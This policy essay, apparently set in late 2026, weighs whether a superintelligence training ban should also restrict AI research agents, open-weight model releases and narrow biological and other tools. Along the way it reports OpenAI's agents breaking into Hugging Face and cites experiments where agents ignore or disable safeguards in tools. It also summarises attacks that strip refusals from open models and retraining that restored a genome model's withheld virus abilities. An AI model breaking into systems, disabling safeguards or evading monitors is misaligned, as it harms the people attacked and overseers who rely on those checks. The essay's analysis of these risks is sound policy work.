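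They estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If researchers' output has risen fourfold since then, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9%. At 15% a point, output would have risen more than ninefold.

This is weak reassurance, because the result depends heavily on *a*. Cunningham and colleagues assume that methods improve by a factor of 3 each year, but one of the other estimates they list is 10. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. A rate of 2.5, which they also list, raises it to 18%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and they think the effect of each point has been growing.

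A ban could also fail without any acceleration. In their model, a threefold improvement in methods raises the index by about 7 points at a fixed level of training computation, which is half of the leading score's recent yearly gain of 14 points. Progress at half speed would still defeat a ban meant to last for decades. Sustaining that pace would require research effort to keep tripling each year, which would be difficult if a ban stopped most of the researchers from working on AI. Agents could supply some of the missing effort, and this is probably the best reason to worry about them under a ban.

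Cunningham and colleagues also describe a possibility that favours a training-only ban. Some methods may help only developers who have enough computation to use them. They illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability C depends on the quality of methods A and on training computation T:

C = min(A, T) × T.

If T is fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more. If AI development works this way, a training limit would stop progress however clever the agents became. Past progress partly fits this pattern, since the largest developers have gained the most from new methods. But those developers also paid for the research, and they had little reason to look for methods that work best in small training runs. Under a ban, only those methods would be useful, and people could set agents to look for them.

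### Agents that anyone can download

Nearly all these figures describe closed models, which their owners could withdraw or restrict if a ban required it. Open-weight models are roughly half a year behind, so the best ones available to download in August 2026 were about as good as those Anthropic was using in February, when Claude led less than 1% of the company's research. If the lag stays the same, downloadable models could lead a quarter of such work by early 2027. This comparison is crude because Anthropic's figure also depends on its internal tools and on how its staff have learned to use Claude.

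Agent software is less of an obstacle. Kirgis and colleagues used OpenClaw, an agent program that works with models from different companies, so that their results would not depend on one provider. Someone with a strong open-weight model could connect it to similar software without the developer's help.

Hardware would limit them more. In August, Anthropic's main internal platform was running about 30,000 research and engineering agents at any one time. Someone with sixteen chips could run far fewer, and would have to split the chips between running the agents and training small models for their experiments. A country outside the agreement that had several thousand chips would be much less limited, and it would benefit most if a company published a model that was already good at AI research.

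### What else the same agents do

Restricting agents would also slow the research that might eventually make a ban unnecessary. In the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, a project that Kirgis and colleagues list, agents worked on training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Safety researchers care about this problem because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The project's developers reported that the agents did better than the humans in their comparison.

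Anthropic's figures suggest that safety researchers use agents heavily. In one week of July, safety work accounted for about 6% of the computation the company used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part that AI drove. Anthropic cautions that computation is a poor measure of effort, since some safety research needs a lot of time and few chips. Even so, most of the agents' work was not safety work.

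Some people argue that a short pause would be enough because AI could do the research needed to control AI, but Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble. The first systems able to do such research might not solve the hard problems quickly, and more capable ones might be uncontrollable. OpenAI, which is building automated researchers, likewise says it cannot assume that safety work will keep pace. These are good reasons not to build stronger agents, but much weaker reasons to take existing agents away from safety researchers during a ban, when nobody would be racing to train the next model.

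Most people who use coding agents aren't doing AI research. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accounts for 4.5% of all public changes to code on GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work, or about 2.6 million a week. A rule that took coding agents away from everyone would do a lot of harm to people who have nothing to do with superintelligence.

### Restricting the tool or restricting its use

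A government could instead let people keep their agents but forbid using them for banned research. This would be fairly practical for models that companies offer as a service. Anthropic says an automated monitor checks every action its internal research agents take, usually within seconds and before the action happens. In August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of them.

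Anthropic built these monitors to catch agents behaving dangerously, which is easier than recognising forbidden research. A request to make a training program run faster looks much the same whether the program trains a medical image classifier, which MIRI's draft would allow, or a general-purpose model. The monitor would need information about who the customer was and what they were building. It would also produce many more doubtful cases than 50 a week, so a provider would need more reviewers or would have to refuse a lot of harmless work. Scher and colleagues warn that checking how people use models could become more expensive as the models improve, and perhaps impossible.

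Nobody can do this monitoring for a downloaded model. A law could still punish people who used the model for banned research, but the authorities would have to find out about it some other way. Restricting use therefore works only while the strongest agents remain available only as services, so a government that chose this approach would also need to stop companies from publishing the weights of those agents' models.

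A rule against the models themselves would have to define which ones it covered. Representative Casar said his and Senator Sanders's bill would halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. If that means full autonomy, Anthropic's index suggests the clause would not cover any model yet. But the clause would probably cover Claude if it means leading a substantial share of the work under supervision, and it would then also affect everything else people use Claude for. A legislator could avoid the choice by forbidding the release of such a model's weights while allowing supervised access, which would at least let programmers and safety researchers use the model.

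Agent software is a poor target for a rule of its own. Any competent programmer can write a basic version, a coding agent can improve it, and it does very little without a strong model.

Software for training across scattered sites is a better candidate for coverage. Restricting only its use would be almost pointless, because the software is dangerous when inspectors can't see who is using it. MIRI's draft already restricts some research of this kind. Restricting publication would leave universities that want to pool their small clusters somewhat worse off, though a government could give them time in a monitored data centre instead. Software already published will stay in circulation, so the restriction would mainly hold back later versions that could handle slower connections and more sites.

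## What would be lost by restricting open release?

A rule against new releases would leave today's open-weight models in circulation, because nobody can recall them. The European bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, and it could keep using them. People would lose later releases, both of private models that their owners might otherwise have published and of new models that developers could still make under a training limit.

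An argument for openness counts against extending a ban to release only if it still holds once training is restricted. Some of the best-known arguments fail this test because they are objections to any ban at all. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg proposes "delivering superintelligence to everyone". A ban on training runs alone would already prevent this, since there would be no superintelligence to deliver and none of the medicines and inventions he expects it to produce.

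### Research by outsiders

Outsiders can test a private model by sending it questions, but some discoveries require access to its internals. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the weights of open models to calculate strings of characters that made the models answer harmful requests. Some of these strings also worked on private models, including ChatGPT. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models and found in each a single pattern of internal activity that controlled whether it refused. When the researchers removed the pattern, the models complied with harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. This finding helped show how shallow refusal training is, but it also gave everyone an inexpensive way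 to strip the safeguards from a downloaded model.

Outsiders can also use open weights to check a company's model when the company doesn't want them to. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* adds that this happened even when the testers downloaded the weights. If the testers had only had access to DeepSeek's own service, they could hardly have told whether the bias came from the model or from a filter on the website.

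Managed access, which lets vetted users work with a model without giving it to everyone, is the usual alternative proposed, and it sometimes serves researchers nearly as well. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o to write insecure code, and found that it then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. They never held the weights. Arditi and colleagues could probably have studied one private model in the same way if its owner had let them read and change its internal activity. But to compare 13 models, they would have needed several companies to agree, and a company has little reason to help with a study likely to embarrass it.

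A training limit makes this loss more serious, because a university could no longer train a large model of its own to study. But managed access would work better under a ban than it does today, because a model would stay at the frontier for years. A researcher who now waits six months for permission may find that the company has already replaced the model. Most of this research could probably continue without further releases if a public body could grant access and companies could not veto awkward projects, but a voluntary scheme run by the companies would be a poor substitute.

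### Concentration of power

Zuckerberg thinks it "inherently problematic" to claim that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. In his example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when they were wrong, but if everybody had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He expects people and institutions with competing interests to check one another in the same way.

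The lawyers in his example are superintelligent, so a ban would take them away from everybody. But a weaker version of the argument survives. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the companies that trained the strongest models before the ban could keep them, and nobody could train a rival of the same size. GPT-5, for example, may have taken 66 times the draft's limit to train. If better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of 3 each year, a lawful developer could train an equal from scratch after

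ln(66) / ln(3) ≈ 3.8 years.

At a factor of 10 a year, others would need 1.8 years to catch up. They could do it sooner through distillation or post-training, but it would take longer if the ban also stopped people from publishing better methods. The owners would therefore keep their advantage longest under the broadest ban, without having done anything to earn the extra years.

Publishing the weights would break this monopoly, though it would not give everyone equal power, because whoever owns the most chips can run the most copies. When discussing misuse, Zuckerberg expects police and armies to stay ahead of criminals because they will have more computation to run "the same models", and sometimes better ones. If he is right, police and armies will also stay ahead of ordinary citizens, so open release would do little to restrain a government that abused its power.

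Open release would also help some people who misuse models. Ding and Anderson write in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that CrowdStrike, a security company, reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. An authoritarian government could download the same model and use it to read its citizens' messages, and no provider could cut off its access.

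A legislature could reduce the owners' power without letting everyone download their models. It could require the owners to serve all lawful customers on equal terms, or to license the weights to several independent hosts. Customers would still depend on a provider that could read their requests, and each additional host would give thieves another place to steal the weights. I prefer these drawbacks to either a private monopoly or full publication of the strongest models, but a government that halted open releases and did nothing about the monopoly would deserve much of Zuckerberg's criticism.

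### Price, competition and independence

Open-weight models are often much cheaper to use. American models can cost up to 30 times more per token than Chinese ones, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). The gap can be smaller or larger for a finished job. In the AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack, the American model cost about twice as much as GLM-5.2 and about 70 times as much as DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

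Part of the saving comes from competition among hosts. Any company with servers can offer an open model, so Amazon, Microsoft and smaller firms push its price down towards the cost of computation, as the Manhattan Institute explains. Customers can also adapt open models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb told congressional investigators that private models gave it only "limited flexibility".

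These advantages attract many customers. In August 2026, open-weight models handled 60% (measured in tokens) of American requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Uren notes that such figures exclude companies that run models on their own machines. They also exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they are a poor guide to the whole market.

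Some of the low prices may not last. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) found that leading Chinese developers were sustaining heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computation, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The wider economic benefit has also not been measured well. The Centre for Future Generations found few studies of open-weight models and cited one on open-source software, which estimated that such software adds about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of open-weight models, because software costs almost nothing to run once written, while every answer from a large model uses expensive hardware.

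For a poorer country, independence may matter more than price. A ministry that runs a model on its own machines can keep using it even if the supplier raises prices or a foreign government bans exports. But the evidence that poorer countries benefit is thin. The Centre for Future Generations cites a surge in GitHub contributors from Africa, Asia and Latin America, which GitHub attributed only indirectly to open AI tools. A country without data centres would also have to rent foreign chips to run a large model, and would then depend on their owner.

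How much of this would be lost depends on which weights a ban covered. A new model trained just under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would use slightly more computation than Llama 2-70B did in 2023, and with modern methods it would be far more useful. If developers could publish such models freely, customers would keep a choice of suppliers and competitive prices. Customers would lose less under a rule that covered only the strongest private models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish those anyway, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*.

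### Defenders who need their own models

Advocates of open models got their best example in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. The company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading private models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with the open model GLM-5.2 on their own servers. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from 25 companies and groups, argues more generally that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

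Managed access might have helped here too. The safeguards got in the way because the providers could not tell defenders from attackers, a problem a provider can solve by vetting defenders in advance. Anthropic already offers Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work. But a company under attack cannot wait weeks for approval, and small hospitals and town councils are unlikely to have been vetted beforehand. Even Hugging Face, which is well known throughout the AI industry, lacked suitable access when it needed it.

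Attackers also benefit from open models. According to the House committees, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks over a few days in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. CrowdStrike signed the July letter in favour of open weights and published its findings about DeepSeek and the 14 countries three months later.

Zuckerberg expects that computer systems would become safer if everyone had strong cybersecurity tools. That may be right in the long run, but defenders have the harder job in the meantime. The investment firm Bridgewater, quoted in Common Dreams' *Ro Khanna Explains 'What's Really Going On' With Series of Tech Outages* (2026), notes that defenders have to patch every flaw before attackers exploit it. Representative Ro Khanna blamed a run of outages at American banks and airlines in November on the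 rush to patch systems after the release of GLM-5.3. Bridgewater found that cyberattacks surged around the time of the release. The timing alone doesn't show that the model caused the outages or the attacks, since private models were also finding flaws. The autumn brought so many serious disclosures that people called it "Black October", and it led Lambert, a prominent writer on open models, to reconsider the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

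A ban would make it more useful to give defenders a head start. A given model can find only so many flaws in a piece of software. If no stronger model were coming, defenders could spend a year using a private model to find and fix those flaws, and its later release would help attackers much less. At present, stronger models arrive before defenders have finished using the last one. Delaying release would not help against someone who wanted to build a stronger AI from the weights.

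### How much risk does one release add?

Many arguments about openness depend on the marginal risk of a release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step test for assessing it. The paper was responding to studies that showed a model could help with something harmful but did not check whether a search engine or existing software would have helped as much. The table applies the test to Epoch AI's finding about GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser.

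| Step | GLM-5.3 and Firefox |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Criminals study a security fix and attack people who have not yet installed it |
| Assess the existing risk | Skilled attackers can do this by hand, and others can try with older open models |
| Assess existing defences | Browsers install updates automatically; providers of private models can refuse requests |
| Look for evidence of added risk | The model produced working attacks for roughly $1,000 each |
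| Ask how easily people could defend themselves | Firefox's developers could deliver updates faster, but some users would still be late |
| State the uncertainties | Nobody knows how many criminals have done this, or how soon another open model could have |

On this evidence, the release added a real risk, but another open model would probably have added it within about half a year. The South Korean breaches count as existing risk rather than added risk, because the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. The test is good at separating the two, a distinction often missed in public arguments about open models.

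The test copes less well with many small releases. Suppose a regulator allows any paper that cuts the computation needed for training by less than a quarter, and 21 researchers each publish a method that saves 20%. If the savings multiply, the computation still needed is

0.8²¹ ≈ 0.009

of the original amount. A model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would then take about 9 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which MIRI's draft requires permission. Every paper passed, because the regulator compared each one with a world that already contained the others.

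The regulator could instead measure all releases from the day the ban began and set a total allowance. This would stop the slow accumulation, but it would treat researchers arbitrarily, since some could not publish papers as good as earlier ones once the allowance had run out. Assessors would also have to consider combinations, since a model and a piece of agent software may each be harmless until they are combined.

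Choosing a baseline is also hard when the aim is to prevent a system that doesn't exist yet. Assessors can count cyberattacks before and after a release, but there are no superintelligence incidents to count. They could instead estimate how much sooner a release would let someone build a forbidden system, though the answer depends heavily on what they compare the release with. Publishing GPT-5's weights would give people a model up to 3.8 years before a lawful developer could train one like it from scratch. It would give them almost nothing beyond the models they can already download, because open models have probably overtaken GPT-5 since its release in August 2025. The second comparison is the sensible one for GPT-5, but the two answers would be much closer for a leading private model of late 2026.

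Much then depends on who has the burden of proof. The signatories of the letter from Nvidia and others want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". The Centre for Future Generations would allow a release only when there was credible evidence that people could manage its risks, with stricter requirements for more capable models. Requiring demonstrated harm would also rule out a ban on training superintelligence, since that harm would come too late to serve as evidence. It would be odd to accept a training limit as a precaution but demand proof of harm before restricting the release of a model that could defeat the limit. But precaution can't justify restricting everything, and a developer should not have to prove anything to release an ordinary model that is no better than those already public.

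### The politics of open models in late 2026

American politicians have argued much more about how to compete with Chinese open models than about whether anyone should publish weights. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the White House and Congress considered proposals to ban or severely limit such models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. Nvidia and others then sent their letter urging lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions". In August, Reuters reported that the Trump administration had told developers it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests.

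Representative Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act would have the Department of Commerce promote American open models and publish assessments of the risks of foreign adversaries' models. A House subcommittee approved it on 1 September (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, accused the bill's supporters of double standards for promoting openness while attaching warnings to other countries' models (*Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*).

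The Manhattan Institute, a conservative research group, proposes giving leading AI companies the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats and the theft of their models. In return, the companies would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of the risks. The institute concedes that these models would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish, which few models would be. A ban that also covered enabling material would reduce the number further, and might leave none if the tests covered a model's usefulness for AI research.

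In November, the two Republican-led House committees recommended a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to leading private models for training. They also want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems (Mint, *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*). Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Republicans will lose control of these plans in January. It is unclear what Democrats will do about open weights. Khanna, a Democrat, responded to the outages by calling for better-organised patching.

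Meta's position on open release has changed with its fortunes. It published the Llama models for years, then pulled back after Llama 4 was poorly received. Earlier in 2026 it declined to release the weights of its Muse Spark model, citing safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model, and promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model. Nolan suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg also asked the government to loosen restrictions on training data, and said Meta's independent directors would have the power to approve its safety criteria for releases.

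Some supporters of open models accuse closed laboratories of using safety rules to hurt their rivals, as Bolt (2026) does in *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*. The laboratories do have a motive, since customers who download a model may not pay for theirs, and Anthropic's head of international, Guillaume Princen, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". But Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic lobbying for help against large-scale distillation, which is a narrower request than a limit on open release. Companies on the other side also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Meta would gain if its rivals' main product became cheap. Legislators should discount what all of these companies say about risk. A rule that bound OpenAI and Anthropic as tightly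 as everyone else would be easier to defend against Bolt's charge.

Chinese developers have relied on open weights to win customers abroad, and the State Council has encouraged this by calling for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. That policy began to shift in October, when China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba then released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking abilities before release. Beijing seems to be worried about cyberattacks and about giving away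 a strategic asset, and has not presented the draft as a step against superintelligence. Still, a government already prepared to keep its best models at home would have less to give up in an agreement that restricted their release.

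## Should narrow tools stay open?

Many of the AI tools that researchers publish do one narrow task, such as predicting the shape of a protein or arranging the components of a computer chip. They cannot hold a conversation, write a program or plan anything. A ban that covers enabling material needs a rule for these tools.

A government could have two separate reasons to restrict a narrow tool. The tool may be dangerous in its own field, for example by helping someone design a more harmful virus, or it may bring superintelligence closer, for example by making AI training cheaper. If a virus-design tool is extremely dangerous but doesn't bring superintelligence closer, a government should restrict it under a law on biological weapons, not a ban on superintelligence.

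### What makes a tool narrow

A narrow tool works in one domain and lacks general abilities. How narrow it is depends on its training data, the range of tasks it can do, whether it can plan and act, and how easily someone could broaden its abilities.

The table compares three scientific models with a coding agent. The first is DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. The second, Evo 2, learned from genomes and can predict the effects of genetic changes. The third, which Google built from its Gemma family of open-weight language models, produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, gives Evo 2 and the cancer model as examples of recent breakthroughs.

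| Tool | Training data | Tasks | Plans and acts? | How easily someone could widen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein sequences and structures | Predicting a protein's shape | No | With great difficulty outside biology |
| Evo 2 | Genomes | Predicting the effects of genetic changes; helping to design genomes | No | Fairly easily within biology |
| Google's cancer model | General text, then biological data | Suggesting hypotheses about cells | Not on its own | Easily, because it began as a general model |
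| A coding agent | Text and code | Most work on a computer | Yes | Already general |

For a ban, what matters most about a narrow tool is how easily it can be made general. Retraining AlphaFold 2 to write essays would take about as much work as starting from scratch, but a language model that has been trained on cell data probably keeps many of its general abilities. This does little harm if the model is based on Gemma, since anyone can already download the original. But a company could take a strong private model, train it further on medical records, call the result a diagnostic tool and publish the weights. Anyone who downloaded them would then have the general model. An exemption for narrow tools would therefore have to consider which model the developer started from as well as what the product is for.

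Someone can also widen a tool without retraining it, by connecting it to an agent. Many biological tools are hard to use because the user has to choose the right one, prepare its inputs and interpret technical output. The Frontier Model Forum cites tests in which agents could already choose and operate several such tools. These tools make an agent more capable in biology but not better at developing AI, so the combination is mainly a biological danger.

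The two grounds for restriction are hardest to separate when a law defines superintelligence by the harm it could do. The early summary of the Sanders and Casar bill included in its definition any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. An agent with a powerful biological tool might come closer to that ability without surpassing people at most other work. Scher and colleagues use a similar test but also require far superhuman cognitive performance, so their definition would probably not cover that combination. Regulators who tested the agent alone could miss the problem, which is a good reason to test agents and tools together, as the Forum recommends.

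### Why ban advocates would leave most scientific tools alone

AlphaFold shows what an open tool can do for science. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the molecules in the chain, often accurately enough to guide experiments. DeepMind published the code and weights and worked with the European Bioinformatics Institute to put predictions for most known proteins in a free database. Two of the model's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

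The database and the weights serve different people. A biologist studying a familiar protein only has to look up its structure, and could do so even if DeepMind had kept the weights private. Someone studying a new or altered protein has to run the model, and someone who wants to improve the model needs the weights and the code. Publishing only a tool's results would therefore preserve much of the benefit, but not for people working on new proteins. Even for them, the tool only speeds up the early work, since a drug company that knows a protein's shape still has years of experiments and clinical trials ahead.

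Scher and colleagues would exempt research on applications such as drug discovery because they mainly fear AI systems that do not remain passive tools and could permanently take power from people. They think misuse of AI tools, including for biological weapons, could cause unprecedented catastrophes, but that humanity would probably survive them. They also call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and hope their ban would do negligible damage outside AI. Exemptions also have a political advantage, because a country gives up less by joining a ban that lets its hospitals and factories keep improving their software.

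A ban that covered only training runs would not automatically exempt these tools. The limits in MIRI's draft are based on the number of arithmetic operations, whatever the model is for, so a genome model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed the limit, and its developers would need one of the draft's special permissions. A training-only ban without such permissions could stop a large medical model that a broader ban with good exemptions would allow.

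### Biological tools that are dangerous

Specialists in biological security have long warned that a narrow tool can still be dangerous. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a policy paper by Smith, Rose and colleagues from the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), described biological tools as "narrow but highly capable". *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), however, reviewed the available studies, found many of them speculative or weak in their methods, and concluded that the models and tools of the time posed no immediate risk.

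CLTR and RAND Europe, part of the research organisation RAND, then assessed the tools themselves in the Global Risk Index of September 2025. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), they divided the field into eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and found 1,131 tools. They scored 57 of the most advanced by combining several ratings, including how much each tool could help with misuse and how mature and available it was.

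RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 AI biological tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that someone should review them case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the Red tools, or at least eight, were open source.

These figures support restricting some tools but not biological AI in general. The 13 Red tools make up 23% of the 57 but only about 1% of all the tools the researchers found. The true share is probably between the two, because the researchers scored only the 57, which they had deliberately picked as the most advanced. The ratings also measure what somebody might do with a tool, whether or not anyone has done it.

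A training limit would do little about the Red tools. Zakaria points out that many biological tools need only modest computation and open data, so limits on chips are unlikely to affect their developers. Inspections of large data centres would also miss nearly all of this work. The 1,131 tools came from 76 countries, and most of the 57 had appeared within the previous 18 months.

Turning a computer design into a weapon also takes much more work. Teran, writing for NTI, a nonprofit working to reduce nuclear and biological threats, reports that AI does not yet help novices much with hands-on laboratory work but helps considerably with computational biology. Governments can therefore also intervene when someone tries to make what they have designed. A US Senate bill, S.3741, would require companies that sell custom DNA to screen orders and check who their customers are. Analysts doubt that its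 screening approach will be enough as AI design tools improve, so it would need regular updates.

Virus-design tools are dangerous whether or not superintelligence is near. If a government put its rules on these tools into a superintelligence ban, the rules might lapse once researchers learned to control superintelligence and the ban ended, even though the tools would be just as dangerous. The agency inspecting for the ban would also need virologists, who could contribute little to its main job. A separate biosecurity law would avoid both problems, and a country could pass it without first deciding whether to ban superintelligence.

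### Leaving dangerous data out

Developers can try to make a biological model safer by leaving the most dangerous material out of its training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts. The developers of ESM3, a protein-design model, left out viral proteins, and the model then did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. The developers of Evo 2 left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model performed poorly on tasks about human viruses.

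The protection in Evo 2 didn't fully last. Some of the same researchers retrained the published model on the kind of data its developers had left out, and its predictions about human viruses improved, even for viruses absent from the retraining data. They reported an improvement over the original model but didn't show that the retrained model was as capable as one trained on everything from the start. Still, the experiment shows that a developer who publishes a model's weights can't count on the excluded data staying out of it.

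Bloomfield and colleagues instead conclude that, if retraining depends on having the right data, governments could control that data. They propose five levels of access. The lowest would cover the vast majority of biological data and impose no restrictions. Higher levels would add checks on users and records of what they download. For the most hazardous data, researchers would send their programs to a secure computer system and receive only results that somebody had checked. They would not be allowed to take away the weights of a model trained on such data.

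Health researchers already use systems like this, including OpenSAFELY in England, though not for large AI training runs. The plan also assumes that models need particular kinds of data to gain particular abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how viruses behave without the experimental data they most want to control. If models can learn enough from ordinary data, the levels would have to change.

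The proposal would restrict only new data, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that people can still retrain a model on whatever is already on the web. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the concern that restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But scientists need data most in the first days, when nobody knows whether an outbreak is significant, so governments would have to be able to lift them almost immediately.

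### Open release or managed access?

Managed access keeps the whole tool available, but only to people the developer has approved. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends grading tools by risk, setting criteria for legitimate users and verifying that applicants meet them. The table compares this approach with open release and with withholding training data.

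| | Open release | Managed access | Withholding training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the tool | Anyone with suitable hardware | Approved users | Anyone, if the developer publishes the weights |
| After a mistake | The developer can't recall copies | The developer can close accounts or change the tool | The developer can't recall copies |
| Cost to science | Little | Delays, and some deserving people refused | Weaker tools for research on the missing subject |
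| Main weakness | Nobody can monitor misuse | Someone may leak the tool or build a similar one | Someone may find the data elsewhere |

Managed access can help some scientists more than a download would. NTI suggests offering tools through user-friendly online services with built-in oversight, which would suit a small laboratory that lacks the hardware or programmers to run a model itself. But if a developer approved only people from famous universities, a good scientist at an unknown institute in a poorer country would be worse off than under open release. NTI wants approval criteria to be transparent and consistently applied. Applicants should also be able to appeal to somebody other than the developer.

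General agents weaken any restriction on a single tool. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents may increasingly be able to reproduce parts of a restricted tool from published research, or find a similar one. It also cites experiments suggesting that safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them. No provider can watch for this when people run agents from downloaded weights. A country therefore gains more from restricting biological tools if the strongest general models also stay private, even though it would restrict the two for different reasons.

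For most tools, the burden of these precautions would outweigh the benefit. Open release makes sense for the 29 tools that fell into neither of the index's categories of concern, and managed access makes sense for those that expert reviewers confirm are seriously dangerous. Withholding data works best in addition to these measures. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if would-be attackers could not get the data needed to retrain a model, developers could worry less about publishing it. Restricting a small amount of data might therefore let scientists keep more of their models open.

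### A theorem prover

An automated theorem prover searches for a proof of a mathematical statement. Many modern provers write the proof in a formal language, and a separate program rejects any invalid step, so the user doesn't have to trust the model that found the proof. Proofs are rarely dangerous in themselves, so the case for restricting a prover depends almost entirely on whether it speeds up general AI development.

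A prover could do this by supplying training data. If one in every 100 attempts produced a correct proof, a million attempts would yield 10,000 correct proofs, and the checker would discard the rest without anyone marking them. A developer could train a general model on the correct proofs to improve its reasoning. The definitions in MIRI's draft include "data generation" among the methods for creating leading models, so research into better ways of producing such proofs could be restricted, even though a prover looks like an ordinary scientific tool.

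A prover's proofs don't improve a general model until somebody trains it on them, and a training limit would cover that run if it were large enough. It is also unclear how far skill at formal proofs carries over to other work, such as choosing research projects. Provers can help people check that software does what it should, including the software inspectors would use to enforce a ban. Leaving provers open seems clearly right, and withholding their data would make little sense because the data is mathematics.

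Depending on its wording, a ban could still cover some narrow tools. The draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a restriction on AI other than machine learning that could cover a prover built entirely from hand-written rules. Computer scientists have worked on programs of this kind since the 1950s. The narrower rule that Scher and colleagues propose probably would not cover such a prover.

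### A vulnerability-finding tool

Some tools look for software flaws that an attacker could exploit. A fuzzer, one simple kind, feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs and records which ones make it crash. Fuzzers are narrow, and defenders have used open ones for years. But the strongest tools for finding flaws are now general models. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* credits Anthropic's Claude Mythos with putting AI-assisted hacking at the top of the American government's AI agenda, because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in the software behind power grids, banks and hospitals. A rule on releasing strong general models would already cover Mythos, so an exemption for narrow tools should not apply to it just because a company markets it for security.

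A narrow tool that finds security flaws does little to speed AI development directly, because it doesn't improve anyone's training method. But it could help someone steal a private model's weights, which would defeat a rule against publishing them. It could also help the owner of a data centre evade monitoring. Scher and colleagues think current chips probably contain flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring, which is partly why they want inspectors on site until the technology improves.

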